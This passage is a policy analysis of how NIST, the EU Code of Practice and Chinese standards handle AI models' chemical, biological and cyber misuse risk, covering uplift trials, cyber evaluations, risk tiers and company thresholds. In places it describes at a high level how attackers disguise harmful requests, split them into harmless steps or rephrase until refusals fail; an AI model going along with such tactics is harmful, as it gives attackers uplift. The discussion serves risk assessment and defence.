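For biology, NIST could name some tasks that are predominantly harmful, such as turning a biological agent into a weapon. A developer can block those with little effect on honest users. The cyber appendix has no such list, and it is hard to see what NIST could have put on one, because someone who asks a model to find flaws in code may be the author trying to fix them or an attacker trying to exploit them.

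NIST gives several examples of how an attacker could make malicious requests look legitimate. A request for a phishing email can look like a request for help with an outreach email. An attacker can also split a job into commands that are harmless separately and malicious only in combination. Whether a request is legitimate usually depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed to a test. NIST accepts that developers may be unable to stop all such misuse without blocking some legitimate work. Developers can learn more from monitoring an account over time than from a single request, but a security researcher's activity may still look much like a criminal's.

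One measure NIST suggests is to alter a model's output so that it becomes less useful mainly to attackers, which avoids the need to judge users' intent. For example, a developer can put a visible watermark on AI-generated video of a real person, which may not bother honest users but hinders impersonators. Code has no obvious equivalent, because an exploit that works for a security tester also works for an attacker.

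Defenders also need the dangerous capability itself. A public health agency can prepare for an epidemic without a model that explains how to spread a pathogen, but a software company has to find flaws before it can fix them. A strict refusal policy might therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, who can look for another model or try to get around the refusals. NIST regards most cyber capabilities as dual-use in some sense, and says that nobody yet fully understands when defensive uses offset offensive ones.

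Cyber harm also builds up differently from biological harm. The main fear about biological weapons is a single catastrophe, and an attacker must still obtain materials and work with them. NIST warns that once someone has automated a step in a cyberattack, they can repeat it on almost any scale without people having to act in the physical world, and may overwhelm defenders. Developers should therefore consider large increases in ordinary crime as well as major attacks on targets such as power grids.

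A developer can estimate the risk of a rare disaster by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. That is hardly possible for millions of small frauds, so NIST suggests starting from what a type of crime costs now and estimating how much the model would add. Single disasters still matter, because several of the costliest cyberattacks in history were worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves.

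Developers could still restrict help according to a task's difficulty and likely impact, rather than its subject. NIST points out that exploiting a common flaw in a website is far easier than breaking into a well-defended operating system or firewall. Such restrictions would not affect students and most programmers, but they would do little to stop the easy, repetitive attacks that automation makes worse.

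### Giving defenders access first

If attackers and defenders need the same capability, a developer can at least try to control who gets it first. For models that are very capable at hacking, NIST suggests a staged release, in which verified organisations and developers get the model early to find and fix vulnerabilities, and unverified users get it later. The EU Code of Practice lists a similar measure among its examples of safeguards. A signatory can limit access to vetted users, widen it gradually as monitoring results come in, and hold back the weights at first. Neither text makes staged release compulsory, though a signatory to the Code might be unable to keep the risk acceptable without it.

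Two developers restricted releases in 2026. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI mainly restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra rather than access to the model. It announced in September that it would release the model first to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen the cyber safeguards for users in a separate programme called Daybreak.

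Restricting only the cyber capability lets far more people use the model for other work. But the defenders' advantage lasts only while the model's refusals work, and NIST describes these safeguards as often brittle, since a model may comply once an attacker rephrases the request. Restricting access to the whole model avoids that weakness as long as nobody steals the model or misuses an approved account. Hackers are better placed than most to do either, and NIST warns that they may use their skills to get into a model they want to misuse.

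However a developer restricts access, a flaw isn't fixed until the software's maker writes a patch and everyone who runs the software installs it. NIST cautions that defenders need time to adopt new tools, that slow patching is a familiar problem, and that many old systems can no longer receive patches. A head start of a few weeks may be enough for a cloud company that updates its own servers centrally, but it is much less useful to a hospital that depends on equipment the manufacturer no longer supports.

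The hospital could even end up worse off. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target anyone who has not updated. A model that helps defenders find many more flaws therefore also leads to many more patches for attackers to study. Defenders should still fix the flaws, since attackers with a similar model would find them anyway. But developers should judge the length of a head start by how long it takes to install patches, not by how quickly the model finds vulnerabilities.

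It is also unclear who counts as a defender. A large bank or software company can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on may find it harder, even though flaws in that program may matter more. Neither NIST nor Samwald and colleagues specify who should verify defenders. In practice the developer decides, so an American company's choice of early users can determine whether a European or Chinese hospital gets its software fixed before attackers catch up.

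## Testing whether a model helps an attacker

A developer needs some idea of what attackers could do with a model to choose sensible safeguards or give defenders a head start. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give the model to people who want to make a weapon and see how far they get. NIST's misuse draft describes safer ways to find out.

### From a threat profile to a test

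For each threat profile, the developer identifies the tasks where the model might help and looks for a way to test them. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the result is unclear or worrying, the developer runs slower, more precise tests. For chemistry and biology, NIST describes four types of test.

Automated benchmarks are standard sets of hundreds or thousands of questions that a computer can mark. They can be repeated quickly on every new version of a model. A model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions by ruling out implausible options, so NIST recommends plausible wrong answers and checks against open-ended versions of the questions.

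Assistant tasks are closer to real use. The tester asks the model for something a person could act on, from a short answer about changing a piece of DNA to a full laboratory protocol. A marking scheme scores the response on accuracy, completeness and whether it would work in practice, often with partial credit.

In an expert assessment, virologists or other specialists judge the model's answers or question it freely, sometimes playing a malicious user. They may find problems that nobody thought to include in a question set. But their judgments are subjective, which makes models hard to compare.

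An uplift study tests people, whereas the methods above test the model. One group gets the model, another gets only the tools they would otherwise have, and both attempt the same task. NIST considers this generally more reliable evidence than expert assessment because it measures what people manage to do. The task can be work on a computer, a plan for a whole attack that nobody carries out, or real laboratory work, which is the most informative option and by far the most expensive.

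Researchers cannot let novices practise on a dangerous pathogen, so they use a safe proxy task, such as making a harmless virus that poses similar technical difficulties. How much the result shows depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real task. NIST therefore wants scientific and security experts to check the resemblance, and suggests using several proxies. Researchers can also test a single hard step. If people fail at that step with the model's help, they will probably fail at the whole process.

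A developer without a laboratory can compare its model with one that others have already studied. NIST gives the example of a model A that provided enough uplift for viral synthesis in laboratory studies. If model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, B's developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. But B could be much less capable than A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more convincing if A had given little help in the laboratory studies.

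Any of these tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers therefore use better prompts, extra software tools or further training to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Attackers may have months to do the same after release, and NIST asks developers to allow for this. When tests disagree about chemical or biological risk, NIST advises developers to err on the side of caution.

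### Putting a number on uplift

The simplest measure of uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 30% of novices complete a task with the model and 10% complete it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. NIST describes comparing the two groups but does not prescribe this formula. Researchers often report a ratio instead, which in this example would be three.

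It matters whether a company quotes the ratio between the success rates with and without the model or the difference between them. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred attempts. The ratio is more useful for judging how far an existing danger has grown, and the difference for judging how many more people could now succeed. Neither measure counts people who would never have tried without the model, because everyone in a study has agreed to try. Both are also averages, so they can hide a few participants who did exceptionally well. NIST suggests looking at those people separately, since one person may be enough to carry out an attack.

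For cyberattacks, NIST gives an example based on time instead of success rates. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on an operation. An attack that used to take ten hours now takes eight, so the attacker can carry out five attacks in a 40-hour week instead of four. In general, if the model automates a share *s* of the time, the number of attacks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 1.25 when *s* = 0.2. The new level of risk is 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the difference, 0.25 times the baseline. If that type of crime now costs its victims $1 billion a year, the model would add $250 million.

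NIST notes that this assumes "perfect efficiency", and the calculation needs several other assumptions too:

- The attacker's time is what limits the number of attacks, and the attacker spends all the time saved on more of them.
- The model does the task as well as the attacker did, and nobody has to check its work.
- The extra attacks succeed as often as the old ones and do as much damage.
- The number of attackers stays the same, and defenders do not respond.

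None of these is likely to hold exactly. NIST points out that each new target may be harder to break into than the last, which would make the true figure lower. But cheaper attacks could attract more criminals, which would make it higher.

The formula is also much more sensitive to the share of work automated when that share is already high. Automating half the work doubles the number of attacks, 80% multiplies it by five and 90% by ten. An evaluator who is unsure whether an agent can do 80% or 90% of an operation is therefore unsure about the added risk by a factor of more than two. If the agent can do everything, the formula no longer applies, because computing costs, the supply of targets and the speed of the defenders would limit attacks instead of the attacker's time.

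Automation is only one of the three ways NIST says a model could increase harm, and their effects can multiply. If a model brought in 25% more attackers, let each attempt 25% more attacks and raised their success rate by a quarter, total damage would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95), assuming the average damage per success stayed the same. A developer that tested each effect separately might consider all three modest.

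### Cyber tests on real and simulated systems

Unlike in biology, testers can often have a model attempt the dangerous task itself when they test its hacking ability. They can give a model real software with known flaws and see whether it finds them. They can also build a "cyber range", an isolated network where the model tries to break in, move from one machine to the next and avoid detection. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a range on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, so testers can record how far a model gets even when it fails to finish.

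A common and cheaper test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Many of these challenges come from competitions for students or professionals. NIST warns that these puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software and are designed to have a solution, so a high score does not translate directly into an ability to attack real targets. A low score is more useful, because a new model that does worse than models anyone can already use is unlikely to be much better at finding real vulnerabilities. Past contestants have also published solutions to many of the challenges, and a model may have been trained on them or may look them up during the test.

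The success rate that should cause concern depends on the attack. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts might be very useful to someone trying out an exploit on their own copy of a program, where failures have no consequences, but nearly useless on a closely monitored network, where one failure may alert the defenders. NIST also suggests recording the cost of each run, since a model often does better with more computing power and evaluators need to know whether a real attacker would pay for it.

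### What trials with people have found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it is not known to cause disease, so this was a safe proxy task in NIST's sense.

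Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

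The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
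| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. It is also the least reliable comparison, because it excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and those excluded may have differed between the two groups.

This does not show that the models were no help, because so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their confidence interval for the main result runs from a success rate with models of about a quarter of the internet group's to one 2.6 times as high.

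They then pooled the data from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do in advance. This analysis suggests that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect on a typical task was unlikely.

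Tests done on computers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using them to their full ability.

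Anthropic's trials show a similar split, though they also differ in date. According to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026), the company found no evidence of uplift in a 2024 test of basic laboratory procedures. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those using Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic then added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

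One explanation for the gap between the computer and the laboratory is that novices lack tacit knowledge. The trial by Hong and colleagues gave some support to this, since both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a lack of tacit knowledge cannot fully explain the gap, because the models also often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported this after the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

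That changes what we can infer from the trial about current models. A better model might not have helped the novices much if they had failed only because they lacked manual skill. But if they failed partly because the model misled them, a model that gives correct advice could help noticeably more. Nobody can say how much more without repeating the trial, since beginners would still have to carry out the new advice in a laboratory.

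A null result on an old model therefore doesn't apply to a stronger one, although a positive result mostly does, because a more capable model is unlikely to be less helpful, at least with its safeguards off. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate worst-case risk. Their participants had only four hours of training in using models, worked alone and could not study the tasks at home. But they did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, as a real attacker would.

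Tacit knowledge can also be overestimated as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so the argument depends heavily on which route an attacker would take.

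### What signatories must test in the EU

The Code (Samwald et al.) comes closest to requiring tests of this kind. It asks signatories for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The tests must be scientifically sound and reproducible, and must include some open-ended exploration. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, so a company cannot test a model with simple prompts if criminals would give it tools. The testing team needs access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

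Uplift studies appear only as example methods, alongside question sets and red-teaming, so a signatory could assess biological risk without running one. That choice might be hard to defend if its rivals run such studies regularly, because the studies would then arguably be part of the state of the art.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. One of two exceptions applies if a signatory looks for evaluators but fails to appoint any, for instance after a public call open for 20 working days. The signatory may then go ahead without them, but must count the missing outside tests as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

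The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no other good reason to think it riskier. This exception seems sensible because it saves companies from repeating expensive tests on every minor variant.

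The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model qualifies if it has been through the Code's full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 also qualifies, provided the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The strongest models of mid-2025 can therefore qualify, including several that Hong and colleagues used. Their trial is somewhat reassuring about those models. Anthropic's planning trial is less so, and a signatory that used Claude Opus 4 as its reference would have to explain why the result didn't matter. It could point to the protections that Anthropic added, but then the new model would need safeguards of similar strength.

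External testing continues after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. Without these terms, evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to publish bad news.

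### Voluntary government testing in the United States

The US government does some of the testing itself. On 5 May 2026, CAISI (now CAISSI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that these build on August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the centre has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

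NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which gives the centre an advantage over most private evaluators because government experts can use secret information about weapons and attackers to design the tests.

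Secrecy also makes the results harder to use. Outsiders who read that the centre has evaluated a model learn little about which tests it ran or how the model performed. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST describes their purpose as sharing information and driving "voluntary product improvements". European signatories must test their models but can largely choose their methods, whereas American developers can decline government testing. When the government does test a model, its tests may well be more thorough than those a European signatory runs. NIST's consultation on uplift evaluations could eventually bring the methods closer together, since European signatories have to keep up with the state of the art wherever it develops.

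### Question banks and refusal rates in China

In China, most testing takes place before a company can offer a generative AI service to the public. The company must assess the service and register it with the cyberspace authorities, a procedure known as filing. TC260 set out the tests in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and takes much the same approach.

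Under TC260-003, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Requiring answers to harmless questions is a good idea, because otherwise a provider could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything.

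The 31 risks mainly concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct, reliability and other people's rights. TC260 included the promotion of terrorism among them. In a general remark, it also told providers to watch for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no test for those abilities. A provider can add questions about weapons to its bank, but the test would still measure how often the model refuses.

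A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, not how useful its answers would be to an attacker. A weak model that gives useless advice about nerve agents would fail, while a very capable one that usually declines would pass. The threshold also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests and an attacker rephrases the same request 20 times, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't quite, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could have a higher chance of success.

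One practical strength of the Chinese tests is that they give every provider definite numbers to meet. The Code leaves signatories to argue about what counts as state of the art, and American developers can decline to take part. But a provider could meet all the Chinese numbers without finding out whether its model helps a novice produce a weapon.

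## Who decides that a weapons-related risk is acceptable

A test can show that a model helps novices, but someone has to decide whether it helps them too much. Two companies could run the same trial, agree that the model raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, and make opposite decisions about releasing it. An acceptance criterion is a rule, ideally written before the test, for turning an estimate of risk into a decision.

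NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, so the limit on acceptable risk could in principle be a number. Aviation regulators take roughly this approach, expecting the maker of an airliner to show that any failure condition that could cause a catastrophe will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The American, European and Chinese texts contain no such number for weapons, though some US state laws define catastrophic harm by deaths or damage. The texts mostly let developers decide what risk is acceptable, but they differ in how much a developer must explain and what it must do when a model exceeds the limit.

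### The organisation's own tolerance in NIST's draft

In the misuse draft, the developer starts making this decision before training. For each threat profile, it estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It then chooses safeguards for the capabilities it expects, taking account of its "risk tolerance", or how much risk it is willing to accept. NIST notes that this tolerance may reflect legal duties but doesn't suggest a level.

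The tolerance can also change, because NIST lists an increase in the model's expected benefits as one reason to revise the plan. A company that finds its model unusually good at drug research could therefore accept more risk than it had planned. This is reasonable in principle, because withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits. But the company would be estimating the benefits of its own product, while other people would bear most of the harm.

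After testing the model and adding safeguards, the developer estimates the remaining risk. If it can't manage that risk adequately, NIST advises it to decide whether to change or delay the release. The developer might add more safeguards, spend more time improving its estimate or give the model to fewer people.

NIST also suggests a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk the developer has estimated and the risk the model may actually pose. After a release, attackers keep learning what the model can do and how to get around its safeguards. The buffer should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. It is optional; NIST describes it in its glossary as something a developer "may choose to leave".

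NIST's firmest advice to stop development concerns model theft. If a developer relies on keeping a model confidential, it should adjust or halt development whenever the risk of unauthorised access becomes too high. For misuse in general, NIST lists a safeguard headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the accompanying text advises only that it "may be appropriate" to change the development plan, including by delaying the work, if other safeguards aren't sufficient.

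Finally, the developer records why it considers the risk within its own tolerance. An outsider could use that record to check whether the developer stayed within its tolerance, but the draft contains no standard for judging whether that tolerance was sensible.

### Tiers and the duty not to proceed in the EU

Signatories to the Code must define risk tiers for the four mandatory risks, which include CBRN and cyber offence. For some other risks, they may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though signatories may add other measures, such as estimates of risk.

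At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the company must describe in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

A model that reaches a high tier can still go on sale if its safeguards are good enough. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for companies that want to follow the Code. In it, the developer compares its test results with the tiers and then checks whether its safeguards are effective enough for the risk it measured. An earlier version describes an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

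The Code makes the safety margin compulsory. Signatories must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out its full ability, and that attackers will defeat the safeguards. They also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and does not specify its size.

If the risk is acceptable with the margin included, the signatory may proceed. If the risk isn't acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the signatory must make it acceptable before proceeding. The signatory keeps the model off the market, or restricts, withdraws or recalls it, as necessary. It also adds safeguards and repeats the whole assessment. The duty covers development and use as well as sale, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

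The EU Code of Practice does not set a level of acceptable risk. It defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable (Samwald et al.). Signatories must estimate probability and severity, but they can do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Two signatories with identical test results could therefore reach different decisions.

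The main constraint on companies is that they must justify their decisions to the EU's AI Office. A company must send the Office its full, unredacted framework within five working days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, it must also send a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. Because frameworks must be state of the art, a company would find it hard to defend a much laxer limit than its competitors', but this helps little if all the competitors are lax.

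The exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model spares the signatory from outside testing and from publishing a summary of the model report, but it does not remove the decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for CBRN but not for cyber offence. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

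### Grades without a stated stopping point in China

According to SESEC, Framework 2.0 sets five risk grades (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious) based on setting, capability and scale. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters want sector regulators to adapt it, and ten days after publishing the Framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

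This approach suits AI in a hospital or a bank, where a regulator knows the setting and can judge what might go wrong. It suits weapons-related risks less well, because a person seeking help with a pathogen may use the same general chatbot as everybody else, and there is no obvious sector regulator to decide what risk is acceptable. The number of users is also a poor guide to biological risk, because a service with a few thousand users could still have one who wants to make a weapon. The formal standard could solve this by putting a model in the top grade for a dangerous capability alone.

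Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a grade at which a developer may not release a model. For loss of control, the Framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations, but these stop a system that is already running. Even if a grade did forbid release, developers would have no legal duty to comply until a regulator or a binding standard adopted the rule.

The filing procedure is the practical barrier. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, the Chinese Framework also proposes filing for AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, and for those in particular industries. Like a European risk tier, this threshold would depend on capability, but passing it would mean registering the system rather than withholding it.

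Of the three governments, China's has the most direct say over whether a public AI service can launch. But it bases that decision largely on tests of which requests a model refuses, so developers, including any Chinese laboratories that set their own thresholds, still mostly decide what level of dangerous capability is acceptable.

### Company thresholds in 2026

American companies have filled much of the gap by setting their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Models at either level require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

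In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk, its first launch at that level. The model's system card described this classification as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk. It began releasing the model two days later, with the restrictions on cyber capabilities described earlier.

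OpenAI's highest level led to stricter controls rather than a ban, which is consistent with the Code if the controls make the risk acceptable. The move from High to Critical took only about seven months, so a company that starts building a tier's safeguards only when a model reaches that tier may be too late.

Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because a model might help a skilled group a great deal with a known agent without enabling it to make a new one. But a company that defined its upper threshold by the amount of help instead of the weapon's novelty might have reached a different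 conclusion about the same model.

Companies can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

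The Code makes no exception to the duty not to proceed for a signatory whose competitor is close behind. One argument for such an exception is that if a less careful rival is about to release an equally capable model, one company's pause may prevent little harm and leave the rival with more influence. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that 12 companies had at the end of 2025 on 65 criteria, based on what other high-risk industries do. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. The gap was widest for risk governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Companies can fairly object that older industries have had decades to develop their methods, but that doesn't explain why so many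 were well behind what their competitors had managed.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose chatbot that counts as a model with systemic risk. It recruits 400 novices to carry out a safe proxy for one hazardous laboratory step in making a known biological agent. It gives half of them the model without safeguards and the other half only the internet.

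In the internet group, 20 of the 200 people succeed (10%), compared with 50 of the 200 (25%) in the model group. The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 20 points would require stronger safeguards. It has added ordinary filters, but a red team can get around them and obtain useful help after several days' work.

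Under NIST's draft, the company would consider a lone actor with little training. The measured uplift is below the company's risk threshold, and the company could choose whether to leave a safety margin. It might also note that the attacker still needs materials and a place to work. If people could already download another model that raises the success rate to 23%, the company could argue that its own model adds only two percentage points. It could then release the model widely, offer it only to approved laboratories or wait. Any of these choices would be consistent with the draft if the company explained it in terms of its own risk tolerance.

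Under the Code, the same company would find it much harder to treat the model as below the 20-point tier. The upper end of the interval is 22 points, and attackers might get better results than the testers did. With a reasonable safety margin, the company should assume that the model has reached the tier and apply the stronger safeguards it promised for it. It would then have to test those safeguards and decide whether the red team's remaining success was acceptable. If not, it couldn't release the model in the EU yet.

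The lighter process for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one is unlikely to help. An earlier model that gave novices no uplift would probably have scored lower on the relevant benchmarks, so the company couldn't claim that the new model qualified.

But the company chose the 20-point line itself. If it had chosen 30, the model would have stayed below the tier even with a margin of several points. The company would have had to justify that choice to the AI Office, which might have been difficult if its competitors used 20. Still, the model's tier would depend more on the argument over where to set the line than on the results of the 400-person trial.

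In China, the chatbot's capability and wide use would tend to raise its grade under Framework 2.0, and TC260 would advise the company to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. The trial result would not trigger any known ban. The company would have to complete the filing procedure to offer the chatbot to the public, but the model could pass despite the uplift. The filing requirement wouldn't apply if the company used the model only in its own laboratory, because it wouldn't be offering a public service.

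Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, the model would probably be High for biology, because the company has measured real help to novices.

### Whether governments should set the limit

The strongest reason for a government limit is that the company receives the income from a release while strangers bear most of the risk. A common limit would also protect careful companies from losing business to rivals that accept more risk.

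AIGI (2025), a research initiative on AI governance at the University of Oxford, also argues for estimating risk numerically. Numerical risk models are best practice in the nuclear industry and aviation. They show how much risk a system poses, not just whether it has a harmful capability, and help determine whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. A company could make these estimates even if the government set no limit on risk, but a limit would be hard to apply without them.

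The trouble is that estimates for biological attacks are extremely uncertain. Suppose a government prohibited any model expected to add more than one successful attack by a novice every 10,000 years. The company would need at least four quantities, for which these figures are invented:

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who would try in a year | 1 | 20 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1% | 20% |
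| Share of those who obtain materials and a workspace | 1% | 10% |
| Added chance of success from the model | 1% | 15% |
| Expected added attacks per year (the product) | 0.000001 | 0.06 |

The high result is 60,000 times the low one, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the range narrows to a factor of about 250, from one attack in 65,000 years to one in 260 years. The legal limit still falls within that range, so the company could call the model safe, a critic could call it illegal, and neither could prove the other wrong. AIGI accepts that the error bars on some risks are unacceptably large, and recommends systematic scenarios for those risks instead.

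If a company makes the decision instead, it faces this uncertainty too and has to make much the same guesses, perhaps without writing them down. A government could also limit something easier to measure, such as how much a model raises novices' success rate in a standard trial. But trials have wide margins of error too. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, was too small for a regulator to have used it to enforce a limit set at a doubling of the success rate. Larger trials would help, but they would cost more and take longer.

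A fixed limit might also fail to account for a model's benefits. A risk could be justified for a model that speeds up vaccine research but foolish for one that mainly writes advertisements. This is a good objection to a single limit for all uses, but not to all government limits. A regulator could let approved laboratories use capabilities that the developer must block in the public version. The regulator would also be better placed than the developer to weigh the benefits against the risks to people who never use the product.

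The third difficulty is secrecy. Government agencies' knowledge of attackers is a reason for officials to help set the limit, but publishing a precise limit might reveal which laboratory steps they consider the real obstacles. A secret limit would avoid this, but companies could not plan for it and outsiders could not check whether it was fair.

Government experts could partly solve this by running the sensitive tests and telling the company whether the result is a concern. The American agreements on classified testing already allow something like this, although companies take part voluntarily. Samwald and colleagues also list proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests on classified material, as an example method.

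These objections are strong against a legal limit on the probability of a biological attack, but much weaker against common capability tiers that a government sets and revises as tests improve. The Code already requires tiers that a company can measure, so a regulator could define a minimum set without anyone having to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. A numerical limit is more feasible for ordinary cybercrime, because there are enough past crimes to estimate a baseline. A government that set one would have to state openly how many extra millions of dollars in fraud it would accept in return for a more useful model.

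## Safeguards: named measures or required results

A government that wants safer AI models can tell developers what to do or what to achieve. Fire regulations do both. One rule might require sprinklers on every floor, while another might require that everyone can get out within a few minutes and let the architect decide how. An inspector can count sprinklers in an afternoon, but they may not save anyone if the exits are too narrow. Testing the escape time is harder, but the result is much closer to what the regulator cares about.

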